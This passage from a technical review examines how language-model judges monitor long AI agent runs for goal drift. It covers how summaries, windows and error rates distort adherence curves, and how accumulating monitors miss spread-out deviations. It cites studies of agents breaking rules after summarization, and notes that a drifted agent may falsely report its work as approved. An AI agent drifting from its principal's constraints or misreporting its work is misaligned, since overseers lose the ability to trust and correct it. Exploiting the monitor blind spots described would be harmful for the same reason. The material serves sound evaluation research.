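| All screenshots, at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus earlier text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The human study covered 126 runs, or an average of 42 per column, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance.

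Much of the gain probably comes from turning images into text. In the first stage, the model is instructed to copy the readable text, not summarize it. Because it reads each screenshot separately, the later stages can cover the whole run without losing small print to reduced resolution. Adding earlier text to the groups of eight screenshots helped by 7 points on the shortest runs and not at all on the others, so including some text alongside the images is not enough. But Nam and colleagues didn't test a judge that reads the full transcript without the matching stage, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from transcription and how much from matching.

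A coding agent's log is already text, so the benefit from transcription would disappear. Raw screenshots don't always lead to such poor results. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, judges that saw raw screenshots did slightly better than judges that saw a summary, though the judges only had to tell success from failure.

Extraction also produced errors that the later stages couldn't correct. One agent recommended a piece of furniture because of its round top and slim legs, which were visible in the product photo. The transcript left these details out, and all three judge models that Nam and colleagues tried failed to recognize that the answer was well supported.

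### Do summaries discard the signs of failure?

In *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that summaries may discard fine-grained signs of failure. Their method, STRACE, has a model read failed runs and improve the agent's instructions. It picks representative failures, traces each one back through the steps that influenced it, and drops the other steps. They evaluate the method by how well the agent performs afterwards, so no judge rates adherence.

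| What the model reads | Question answering | Web tasks | Program verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original agent) | 37.0% | 10.8% | 42.5% |
| Summaries of the runs | 64.3% | 15.1% | 45.3% |
| Full runs (TextGrad, an earlier method) | 62.0% | 17.3% | – |
| Steps that influenced the failure (STRACE) | 68.5% | 23.7% | 58.5% |

STRACE beat the summaries on all three benchmarks, by 13 points on program verification. The summaries' loss of important details could explain this, but so could other parts of STRACE. When Chang and colleagues left out the tracing and used full runs, success fell only from 56% to 54%. When they left out the selection of representative failures, it fell to 46%. The comparison between summaries and full runs is also inconclusive, because each did better on one of the two benchmarks that have results for both.

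### What carries over from agents to judges

Most research on shortened histories concerns agents, which need to know what to do next, whereas a judge needs to know whether the agent has done what it should.

Chen tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as a ban on emails outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the user asked for something that the rule forbade. With the full history, no model broke its rule, but after one summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs. Three judge models checked 81 of the summarized histories and found, by majority vote, that the rule had survived in 18 and disappeared from 63. The tested models broke none of the surviving rules and 40% of those that had disappeared.

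If a summary drops a rule, a judge reading that summary won't see the rule either. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The rule survived when it was in the system message, which the software didn't summarize. Repeating the rules word for word after each summary took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. These results suggest that a judge should receive the assigned goal, including any constraints the agent learned during the run, separately from the summary.

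The agents' violation rates don't apply to judges. An agent without the rule has a user pressing it to act, while a judge without the rule may object to the action on general principles. Summarizing raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for widely accepted ones, such as not deleting a production database. A judge would probably show a similar difference, since it can infer widely accepted rules from common sense, but not a company's spending limit.

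Lindenbauer and colleagues found that coding agents did about as well with masked tool results as with summaries. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, their strongest model, agents solved 54.8% of tasks with masking, 53.8% with summaries and 53.4% with the full history. Both methods roughly halved the cost. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, agents solved the most tasks with the full history (40.4%), followed by masking (36.4%) and summaries (31.4%).

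Qwen3-Coder's runs were also about 15% longer with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make an agent stop. If so, a judge that reads the same summaries might also be too optimistic. But they didn't check whether the summaries left out such signs, and with the smaller Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead.

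Masking would work well for a judge in the school example, because the agent's own actions show all three substitutions. It would work poorly in the stock-trading simulation, where the evidence of drift by inaction is a portfolio listing, a tool result that masking would hide. An agent can request the listing again, but a judge that only reads what it receives can't.

### Who writes the summary?

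Using the agent's own summary requires the least extra work, since many agents already produce one to save space. But it is risky because an agent that has come to treat its task as counting bins is likely to describe the task that way, and the judge then reads the drifted goal as the original.

If the judge writes the summary, it can focus on the constraints, but its mistakes affect later ratings. A judge that accepts the removal of two schools at step 4 may record it as "resolved missing data", and at step 12 that phrase is its only record of the removal.

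A third model has no earlier verdict to defend, but its quality matters a great deal. Chen had each of three models write summaries for all three to act on, with 15 runs per combination. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule:

| Writer of the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

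GLM rarely broke the rule after reading its own summaries but broke it in about half the runs with other models' summaries. Changing the model that writes the summaries could therefore change the ratings, even if the judge and the agent stay the same.

The writer also needs to be given the assigned goal, or it has no reason to record that the analysis covers four schools. The goal alone isn't enough, though. Chen's writers were given the rule and still left it out, because their summaries were meant to help continue the task. A writer that is given the goal may also include a verdict, such as "all constraints met", which the judge might repeat. Requiring the writer to record the number of schools at each step makes this less likely.

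### Can the judge check the summary against the log?

A judge with access to the log can check a claim in the summary if the summary gives the step number. *AgentRx* allows this check by giving its judge both the list of violations and the full trajectory, and the judge may overrule the list. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) also supplies both, and states that an empty evidence log does not prove safety.

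Omissions are harder to check, because the judge has no step number to look up. Chen and colleagues found a partial solution for agents. While one model writes the summary, the agent works for another two to four steps on average with its full history. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans that those steps relied on. Checking summaries this way raised success on coding tasks by up to 8.8 points over unchecked summaries.

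The same check could fail for drift, because an agent that has dropped a constraint no longer relies on it. Its next steps therefore give the judge no reason to restore the constraint to the summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its judge must cite evidence from the log for every score, but the scores measure whether a summary preserves what the agent needs to continue.

An extraction with a row for every step makes some omissions visible, since a judge can see that step 7 has no entry under "measure" and check that step in the full log. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that even the full text of a trajectory may not capture all of the agent's effects on files or running programs. In that case, the judge would have to inspect the files itself.

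## Can a falling adherence curve come from the judge and not the agent?

A falling adherence curve can come from the judge and not the agent. The curve plots the share of steps that a judge rates adherent against the step number. When the judge sees the full history, its input grows with every step, and its accuracy can change as the input gets longer. If the curve falls, the agent may be departing from its goal more often, or the judge may be making different mistakes. The two effects can also cancel out, so the curve stays flat while the agent drifts.

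### The flag rate

Let p be the true share of departing steps at some point in the run, h the judge's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. The judge's flags fall on two groups of steps. Departing steps that it catches make up p·h of all steps, and adherent steps that it wrongly flags make up (1 − p)·f. The share of steps it flags, q, is the sum:

q = p·h + (1 − p)·f

All four quantities can change as the run continues, but the developer sees only q. The adherence curve shows 1 − q. Here are two invented ways in which it can mislead:

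| | True departures (p) | Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | Steps flagged (q) | Steps rated adherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 5% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 6.4% | 93.6% |
| Late, false drift | 5% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Late, hidden drift | 10% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5.8% | 94.2% |

In the false drift, the agent departs as often as before, but the flag rate, q, almost doubles. The lower hit rate lowers q by 1.5 points, and the extra false alarms raise it by 7.6. When departures are rare, the false-alarm rate applies to nearly every step, so a small rise in it moves the curve more than a large fall in the hit rate.

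In the hidden drift case, the agent departs twice as often, but the adherence curve rises slightly. If f is 0.02, any late hit rate below 0.46 would hide the doubling.

Error rates can change by this much in practice. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three judges that rated whether web agents' runs succeeded. Of the runs that experts considered successful, the judges marked 12–16% as failures in the shortest third of all runs and 52–82% in the longest third. The judges included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. Ameur and colleagues caution that the figures don't show that length alone is the cause, since long runs differ from short ones in other ways.

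A judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate can rise together. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that judges that reviewed more planned actions at once caught more errors but also rejected more correct actions.

### Correcting the curve

If h and f are known, the flag rate gives the true rate of departure:

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction gives (0.125 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 5%, in the false-drift case and 10% in the hidden-drift case, both of which exactly match the true rates.

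They are right because the calculation uses the late values of h and f. A developer who measured the judge on early steps would use 0.90 and 0.02 throughout. The correction would then give 11.9% for the false drift and 4.3% for the hidden one, hardly better than no correction. Ameur and colleagues derive the general error. In the notation used here, with h₀ and f₀ for the rates the developer measured, it is

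error in p = [p(h − h₀) + (1 − p)(f − f₀)] / (h₀ − f₀)

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of coding agents on 250 software issues. The judges' uncorrected estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 percentage points. Correcting them with the judges' error rates on the older version raised the error to 19.5 points. Some of the increase may be noise, because the correction also magnifies any inaccuracy in the measured rates. Early and late steps of one run may differ less than two versions of an agent do, but the developer has the same reason to measure the rates again on late steps.

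The correction also becomes unstable when h and f are close, because it divides every error by their difference. If h − f is 0.5, a one-point error in q becomes a two-point error in p, and if h − f is 0.05, it becomes 20 points. In real data on biology questions, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge's h − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the corrected scores could rank the wrong model higher with high confidence.

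The formula returns a negative rate of departure whenever q is below f. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated check flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. For that batch, the correction gives zero or less, whatever the hit rate. The paper also warns against mixing units. Its measured hit rate of about 0.2 was for patterns of defects, while the check counted flags by turn. Similarly, a hit rate measured on whole runs can't correct a curve of single-step ratings.

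Measuring the judge's error rates on late steps takes many labels. If 5% of late steps are departures, a random sample of 100 contains about five. If the judge catches three of them, its estimated hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. The labels must also cover different kinds of run. Ameur and colleagues sorted simulated runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the runs they wanted to correct were in groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. That share rose to 80% with 4,800 labelled runs.

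They recommend a random human audit instead, which doesn't require h and f at all. In its simplest form, people label a random sample of steps from each part of the run, and the developer calculates

p ≈ q + average of (human label − judge's flag) over the sample

where a departure or a flag counts as 1. Suppose people label 200 late steps in the false-drift case and find 10 departures, while the judge flagged 25 of the same steps. The average difference is −7.5 points, which brings the flag rate of 12.5% down to 5%.

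The margin of error is then about 4.6 points either way, so the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 9.6%. The human labels alone would give a smaller margin, 3 points, because this judge adds more noise than information. More refined versions of the method give a poor judge less weight. The audit can find departures the judge missed only if the sample includes steps the judge passed.

### How windows and summaries distort the curve

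With a sliding window, the judge's input stops growing once the window is full. If the error rates stay constant as a result, the curve moves in the right direction but too little:

change in q = (h − f) × change in p

If the judge flags 60% of departures (h = 0.60) and wrongly flags 10% of everything else (f = 0.10), doubling the departure rate from 5% to 10% raises the flag rate only from 12.5% to 15%.

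The judge's error rates won't stay constant if it needs evidence that has left the window. Suppose all early departures are visible in the window, and the judge catches 90% of them. Late in the run, half of the departures break a rule that appears only in the dropped steps, so the judge flags those just 2% of the time, the same rate at which it flags adherent steps. Overall, it now catches 46% of departures. If the true rate of departure stays at 5%, the flag rate falls from 6.4% to 4.2%, and the agent seems to have improved. If the window drops a permission instead of a prohibition, the judge flags steps that were allowed, so the false-alarm rate rises and the adherence curve falls.

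Summaries can cause the same two errors, since they lose both rules and approvals. They can also make ratings jump whenever the software rewrites the summary, because the judge's input shrinks and can lose facts at that step. Under Lindenbauer and colleagues' schedule, jumps at steps 32, 53 and 74 in many runs would suggest that the summary is the cause. This reasoning fails if the agent works from the same summary, because its behavior could change at those steps too.

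Even when the amount of text is fixed, a change in the agent's work can change the judge's errors. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports that judges accepted more of the failed patches when a more capable agent had written them. On customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not count towards the official score. If an agent picks up a harmless habit halfway through a run, a judge could similarly mistake it for drift.

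The company behind the judge may also update the model without notice. *Who Drifted* (by a different Li, 2026) proposes a check in which the judge keeps re-rating a fixed set of items that people have labelled. The agent can't affect those items, so a change in their ratings must come from the judge. The method detected an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 test runs. But it only covers the kinds of item in the fixed set. If those items all have short histories, their ratings can stay the same while the judge fails at step 400 of a long trajectory.

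### Time to drift and the first false alarm

Developers may want to know how long an agent works before it drifts. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as a relapse, suits this question. The hazard at step t is the chance that the event happens at that step, given that it hasn't happened before. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still without the event after step t is

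S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

where n_s is the number of runs that reach step s without the event and d_s the number in which it happens at that step. A run that finishes without the event counts in n_s up to its last step and then drops out. It doesn't count as a failure.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used this method on 84,540 runs of a version of the marshmallow test. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. The agent took the small reward in 14,025 runs. The software recorded the agent's choice, so no judge had to decide when the event happened.

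Drift usually leaves no such record, and the obvious substitute is the first step that the judge flags. One false alarm is then enough to make a faultless run count as drifted. Over n adherent steps with independent errors, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula as for the single-step judge in *iOSWorld*:

| False-alarm rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
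| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the judge flags at least one step in half of all faultless runs by step 69. A developer who treated the first flag as the start of drift would wrongly report that a faultless agent typically drifts after 69 steps. If an agent does drift at step 150, there is a 78% chance that the judge has flagged an earlier step.

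The first flag can also come too late. Suppose the judge's hit rate is 0.6 and only 5% of steps after the onset are departures. The judge misses the onset 40% of the time. When it does, its first correct flag comes about 33 steps later on average.

If the judge's false-alarm rate rises as the history grows, the estimated hazard rises too. A rise from 1% to 3% would triple the apparent hazard of an agent that never departs. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which models when language models become inconsistent in conversation, includes prompt length as a predictor. Doing the same for a full-history judge wouldn't solve the problem, because input length and step number rise together and their effects would be hard to separate.

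### How often judges flag a faultless run

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 237 solutions to physics problems, of which 130 contained no error. In the stepwise version, the judge saw the problem and steps 1 to k, and decided whether step k introduced the first error. A solution counted as flagged if the judge flagged any of its steps. The judges looked for false claims about physics, not departures from a goal.

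Specificity, the share of faultless solutions with no flag, ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek therefore flagged 82% of the faultless solutions. Accumulation does not seem to explain this, because DeepSeek flagged even more of them (92%) when it read each solution whole and gave one verdict. Fable 5's specificity was nearly the same when it judged whole solutions (0.961).

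Averaged over the judges, balanced accuracy (the mean of the hit rate and specificity) was slightly lower for the stepwise version, at 0.614, than for whole solutions, at 0.637. Yeadon and colleagues warn that the stepwise version changes several things at once. It hides the later steps, splits up the solution and asks for a decision at every step, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one change.

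A judge that rarely flags faultless short runs can still flag many faultless long ones. If the solutions had about ten steps each, Fable 5's specificity of 0.967 would correspond to a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.3% per step. If errors were independent across steps, the judge would flag 29% of faultless 100-step runs.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A judge that misunderstands one run's goal may flag half the steps in that run and none in other runs. If this happens in 2% of faultless runs, the false-alarm rate is 1% per step, but only 2% of those runs have a flag. If the judge instead raises one false alarm in every 100-step run, the rate is still 1% per step, but every run has a flag. A developer therefore can't work out from the per-step rate alone how many faultless runs the judge will flag.

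*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025) avoids the assumption by controlling false alarms over the whole run. Its method predicts whether an agent's final answer will be wrong, but part of it works for any score that rises with suspicion. The developer collects successful runs, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that few of these maximum scores exceed it. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of successful runs will raise an alarm, the developer needs to collect at least 59 successful runs. The guarantee holds only for new runs of the same kind. Longer runs, for example, give the score more chances to exceed the threshold. A stricter threshold also makes the judge miss more real failures.

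Repeated checks on the judge have the same problem. *Who Drifted* tested a common procedure that runs an ordinary significance test after every new observation to compare the judge's recent ratings with human labels. The procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the cases where nothing had changed.

### When the mix of runs changes the curve

The estimated hazard can change even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% hazard of drift at every step and the other half have a 1% hazard. The average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. By step 31, most runs of the 10% tasks have already drifted, so the remaining runs are mostly of the 1% tasks and the average hazard is 1.5%. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works, although the hazard never changes within any task.

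Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this problem affects a well-known measure of agents' abilities, the curve relating an agent's success rate to the time a human needs for the same task. Some analysts had concluded from these curves that the hazard of failure falls as a task continues. Zhao proves that many of them are also compatible with a constant or rising hazard.

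Repeated runs of each task help distinguish these explanations. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao applied this idea to public data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that the data did not establish a falling hazard for any model. The result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that a long task is like a short one that continues. For adherence curves, repeated runs can reveal a changing mix of tasks, but not a judge whose errors grow in the same way in every run.

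### Very long runs with almost no drift

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) includes the longest runs with published adherence ratings. Agents built browser games from a written specification, with no starting code. Runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the longest took 14,407. An LLM reviewer judged a sample of each agent's actions on goal retention and plan adherence. Goal retention is whether the action still serves the task, including any approved changes. Plan adherence is whether the action follows the plan the agent wrote before coding.

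These are the results for the largest tasks, by quarter of the run:

| Agent's model | Measure | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Goal retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Goal retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
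| Kimi K3 | Goal retention | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Plan adherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

GLM-5.3, the fourth model, had 100% goal retention over full runs. Kimi K3's lowest figure comes at the start, so its results don't suggest gradual drift. Many of its deviations broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when the instructions asked only for a plan. Excluding these deviations raises its goal retention over all builds from 96.1% to 99.3%.

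How far these figures can be trusted depends partly on what the reviewer saw. It worked from the development logs, using up to eight randomly drawn actions from each quarter, or about 8% of all actions. Bai and colleagues say it didn't always see the full context around an action, but they don't specify how many earlier steps it saw, so the set-up can't be classed as full history or as a window of known length.

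A sample this small can easily miss rare departures. If a run contains five departures and the sample covers 8% of its actions, the sample has a 66% chance of missing all five. The rates also exclude any actions the reviewer marked "unclear".

The checking procedure also favoured high scores. A different reviewer checked every action that the first had labelled as deviating, but only a random fifth of the whole sample had a full second review, so the procedure removed false alarms more thoroughly than it found missed deviations. The two reviews gave the same goal label in 92% of cases, but kappa was only 0.44 because almost every label was "aligned".

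By the flag-rate equation, a flag rate near zero means the reviewer raised few false alarms and caught few departures. This could happen because the agent never departs or because the reviewer never notices. The reviewer probably does notice some departures, since it flagged Kimi K3's rule-breaking and GPT-6.1 Sol's departures from its plan late in the run. The most reasonable reading is that these agents rarely abandoned the task in a way visible from a single action and its surroundings. The reviewer could still have missed a slow departure made up of individually reasonable steps.

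GPT-6.1 Sol's results also show why a judge needs to see approved changes. Each approval changed the goal, but the original plan stayed fixed for the whole run. In the last quarter, 8.6% of the agent's rated actions departed from that plan, while its goal retention stayed at 100%. Nearly all of the off-plan work served the goal, typically because it was part of an addition approved after the agent wrote the plan.

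Suppose a judge saw only the original request. It would mistake approved additions for departures, and its false-alarm rate would rise as they accumulated. If 8.6% of late steps carry out approved additions, and the judge flags all of these and 2% of the rest, its flag rate is 10.4%, up from 2% early in the run, before any additions. The adherence curve falls from 98% to about 90% even though the agent has done only what its principal approved. To avoid this, the judge has to see the principal's own approval, because an agent that has drifted may also report that its extra work was approved.

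## Which set-up suits which kind of drift, and how can it be tested?

How much history a judge needs depends on where the evidence of drift appears in the trajectory. In this table, the judge always sees the goal as the principal first stated it.

| Case | Example | Least history that reveals it | Is a 20-step window enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure visible in one step | The agent edits a file in a forbidden directory | None beyond the step itself | Yes |
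| Cumulative departure | Small purchases add up to more than the limit | Every step that adds to the total, or the total | Only if all those steps fit |
| Breach of an early constraint | The agent breaks a rule from a policy file it read at step 12 | The text of the rule | Only up to step 31 |
| Omission | The agent publishes code without running the tests | Every step so far, or a list of completed duties | Only if the whole run fits |
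| Approved change of plan | The agent sends an email that the user allowed at step 30 | The user's approval | Only up to step 49 |

An approved change is not a departure, but a judge that can't see the approval would wrongly flag it as one. Timing also matters for omissions. An agent that hasn't run the tests may still run them before it publishes the code, so the publication is the step to rate.

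Developers rarely know in advance which of these cases will occur, and one run can contain several. The full history covers every row, but it is expensive and the judge may overlook part of it. Mixed set-ups are meant to cover the same rows with less text.

### The goal and approvals beside a recent window

The simplest mixture shows the judge the original goal and every later constraint or approval in the principal's own words, with step numbers for the later ones, along with the last 20 steps. If the goal and approvals take 2,000 tokens, the prompt at step 400 of the invented run grows from 30,000 to 32,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the input for each rating costs 32 cents, compared with $12 for the full history.

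Showing the judge the user's goal makes a large difference. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on a security agent's out-of-scope tool calls. Seven of them caught almost none of the calls until the prompt included the user's request, and then all eight caught between 60% and 94%.

Software can copy the user's messages without a model deciding which ones matter. Constraints in documents are harder to pick out, because a policy file reaches the agent as a tool result and looks like any other file. Someone has to mark such files in advance, or a model has to recognise them. This set-up also does not help the judge detect cumulative departures or omissions.

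### A running record

Those two cases need a record that software updates during the run. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a monitor that records the facts established so far and their sources, the constraints in force, and the obligations not yet met. In its example, the monitor blocks a refund because the agent has not verified that the customer returned the item. In a shopping task, the same record would hold the total spent.

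Such a record can be tiny. According to *Global Coherence* (2026), two histories can share one record exactly when every possible continuation is valid after both or after neither. For a budget of B units and k obligations that the agent must complete before it finishes, the smallest exact record takes

⌈log₂(B + 1)⌉ + k bits

plus a marker for whether the run has ended. The outer brackets mean rounding up. A $1,000 limit in whole dollars and three obligations need 13 bits, however long the run. In the earlier spending example, a judge without a running total had to see 41 purchases.

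The formula gives the size of the record but doesn't measure how well a judge would use it. Ordinary code can add up payments, but a model may have to decide whether an obligation has been met. A wrong entry would affect every later rating. The record also won't show departures that nobody thought to track. If the agent relies on information that can change, the record needs to include when the agent read it. *Global Coherence* gives the example of an agent that places an order using a price quote it read five turns earlier.

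### Scores that add up weak signs

Some departures consist of several steps that are each slightly off. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, describe a monitor that adds these small deviations together:

s_t = 0.85 × s_(t−1) + u_t

Here u_t is the deviation of step t, and s_t is the accumulated score. At each step, a model describes how the action relates to the task and the earlier steps, and fixed rules turn the description into u_t. The monitor raises an alarm if s_t exceeds 0.65 or a single u_t exceeds 0.75, among other triggers.

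In one run, an agent finished adjusting a computer's volume at step 4 but carried on with unnecessary checks. The next three steps had deviations of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.54, all too small to trigger the single-step alarm. The accumulated score rose from 0.47 to 0.78 and then 1.20, passing the limit at step 6. In another run, an agent answered a question about a company's finances and then added two needless cross-checks. The score peaked at 0.636, just below the limit.

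The factor of 0.85 gradually reduces the weight of earlier steps. If every step has the same deviation u, the score levels off at u / 0.15, so any steady deviation above 0.0975 eventually triggers the alarm. A steady deviation of 0.10 triggers it after 23 steps. He et al. tested runs that averaged 7.9 steps, too short for this build-up to matter. In a 400-step run, a monitor that gave harmless steps a deviation of 0.10 would always raise a false alarm.

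The score can also make the opposite error and miss deviations that are spread out. If one step in ten has a deviation of 0.5 and the others have none, the score never rises above about 0.62, so an agent could deviate 40 times in 400 steps without triggering the accumulation alarm. The score therefore suits deviations that come close together and can't replace a running total of money spent. It takes about one model call per step, plus two at the start to work out what the task requires.

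### Judges that search the log

A judge can have tools to search the stored log and open any step, instead of receiving a fixed extract. It can then look for an early approval or check whether the agent ever ran the tests.

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested whether more searching helps a judge find the error behind a failed run. The judge first searched the log and gave an answer. In three further rounds, the prompt told it to challenge that answer and look at evidence it had not yet examined. A control version only asked it to reconsider. The benchmarks use different scoring measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

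| Logs (median length) | Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After more searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (286,000 tokens) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL (100,000 tokens) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| AgentRx (7,200 tokens) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
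| AgentRx | GPT-5.5 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Who&When (2,400 tokens) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Who&When | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

More searching improved scores on long logs and lowered them on short ones. In a short log, the judge has usually read everything in the first round, so further prompting mostly leads it to abandon correct answers. The gain disappeared in the longest third of the MegaRCA-Mix logs.

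On TRAIL, the extra rounds raised the cost per run from $1.59 to $3.43 for Opus 4.8 and from $2.22 to $5.83 for GPT-5.5. A majority vote of four separate Opus answers cost even more, $6.52, and lowered the score to 0.430, so spending more didn't help by itself. Even after four rounds, Opus had read only about 24,000 tokens of distinct text per TRAIL log, so a judge that searches the log can still miss a departure it has no reason to look for.

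Because the first answer also came from a judge with search tools, these results compare more searching with less. They don't show how a searching judge compares with one that receives the full history in its prompt.

*AJ-Bench* comes closer to that comparison. It had the same models judge task success from either the trajectory alone or the trajectory plus tools for inspecting the live environment, such as the files the agent had changed. Tools raised the F1 score from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Part of the gain may come from information that the trajectory did not contain.

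The average combines two kinds of error, which the tools affected differently. On file-management tasks, giving DeepSeek tools cut the share of successful runs it wrongly rejected from 30% to 9%, but it accepted about half of the failed runs with or without tools. On these tasks, a developer using the tools to catch departures would get fewer false alarms but catch about the same share of departures.

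A judge can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. One agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files, found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but accepted the run because it found the agent's interpretation defensible. In the file-management tasks, most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading tool output or reasoning badly about correct evidence, and few came from failing to use a tool.

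*AJ-Bench* gives no price per run but describes the cost as substantially higher. Because of that cost, it tested its additional judge models on only three of the seven task groups. Searching is even harder to afford in live monitoring, where checking each of 400 steps at $1.59 a search would cost $636. Searching is more practical for finished runs, or for steps that a cheaper judge has already flagged.

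### A test with paired runs

A developer can test which set-up works for a particular judge with pairs of runs. Suppose a coding agent must never switch off a security check. In the clean run, it reads the settings file at step d and leaves the check on. In the altered copy, it switches the check off at that step. In both runs, the agent publishes the code at a later step t. The text of step t is identical, but publishing is adherent in the clean run and a departure in the copy.

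The test then works as follows:

1. Collect clean runs and make an altered copy of each, with a departure at a known step. The two must be identical up to that step, as they were in the drift examples that He and colleagues built. Afterwards, re-run the remaining actions so that the tool results are real.
2. Give people the full log of every run, without telling them which version it is, and have them label step t. Remove pairs in which their labels don't match the intended ones.
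3. Fix the judge model, the rated step, the question and the answer format. Change only the history shown. Liu and colleagues built their judge's prompt this way, with the history and the question as separate choices.
4. Vary the length of the run and the position of the departure independently.
5. Judge the same prompts several times, with all set-ups mixed together in one session.
6. Report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for every combination.

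With three lengths and three positions, there are nine combinations. The table shows how far back the departure lies from the rated step:

| Rated step | Departure 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 steps back | 50 steps back | 10 steps back |
| 200 | 180 steps back | 100 steps back | 20 steps back |
| 400 | 360 steps back | 200 steps back | 40 steps back |

A 20-step window includes the departure in only one of the nine cases, where it is 10 steps back. In the other eight, the two versions should look identical within the window, so the judge's discrimination between them should be zero. If it isn't, a later step probably reveals the departure, for example by mentioning that the check is off. The full history always includes the departure, so any drop in the judge's discrimination with the full history has to come from the judge.

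Two cases in the table also help to separate the effect of length from that of distance. The departure is 90 steps back in one 100-step case and 100 steps back in one 200-step case. A large difference in ratings between them would suggest that total length or relative position matters more than distance.

To lengthen a run, the developer should add the same steps to both versions, using ordinary, adherent work on the same task. Unrelated text would make the departure stand out, and the test would be too easy. For the other rows of the first table, the altered step would be an extra purchase, a missing test run or a refusal in place of an approval. Departures visible in one step need a different design, because the rated step itself has to change.

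The full-history part of this test is expensive. With 100 pairs, nine combinations and three repeats, each set-up needs 5,400 ratings. At GPT-6 Astra's prices without caching, the input costs about $35,000 for full history and $1,600 for the 20-step window. Rating everything once and repeating the ratings for only 20 pairs would cut the full-history cost to about $16,000.

Repeats are necessary because a judge can change its verdict on an unchanged prompt, as Mohammadi's support-desk judge did between August and October. Its hit rate on some faults changed by up to 54 points.

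Labels also need checking. When He and colleagues had a second model mark where drift began in a sample, it chose the intended step 63% of the time and came within one step 84% of the time. Scoring a judge on the exact step would therefore count some reasonable answers as errors.

### Why the clean copies matter

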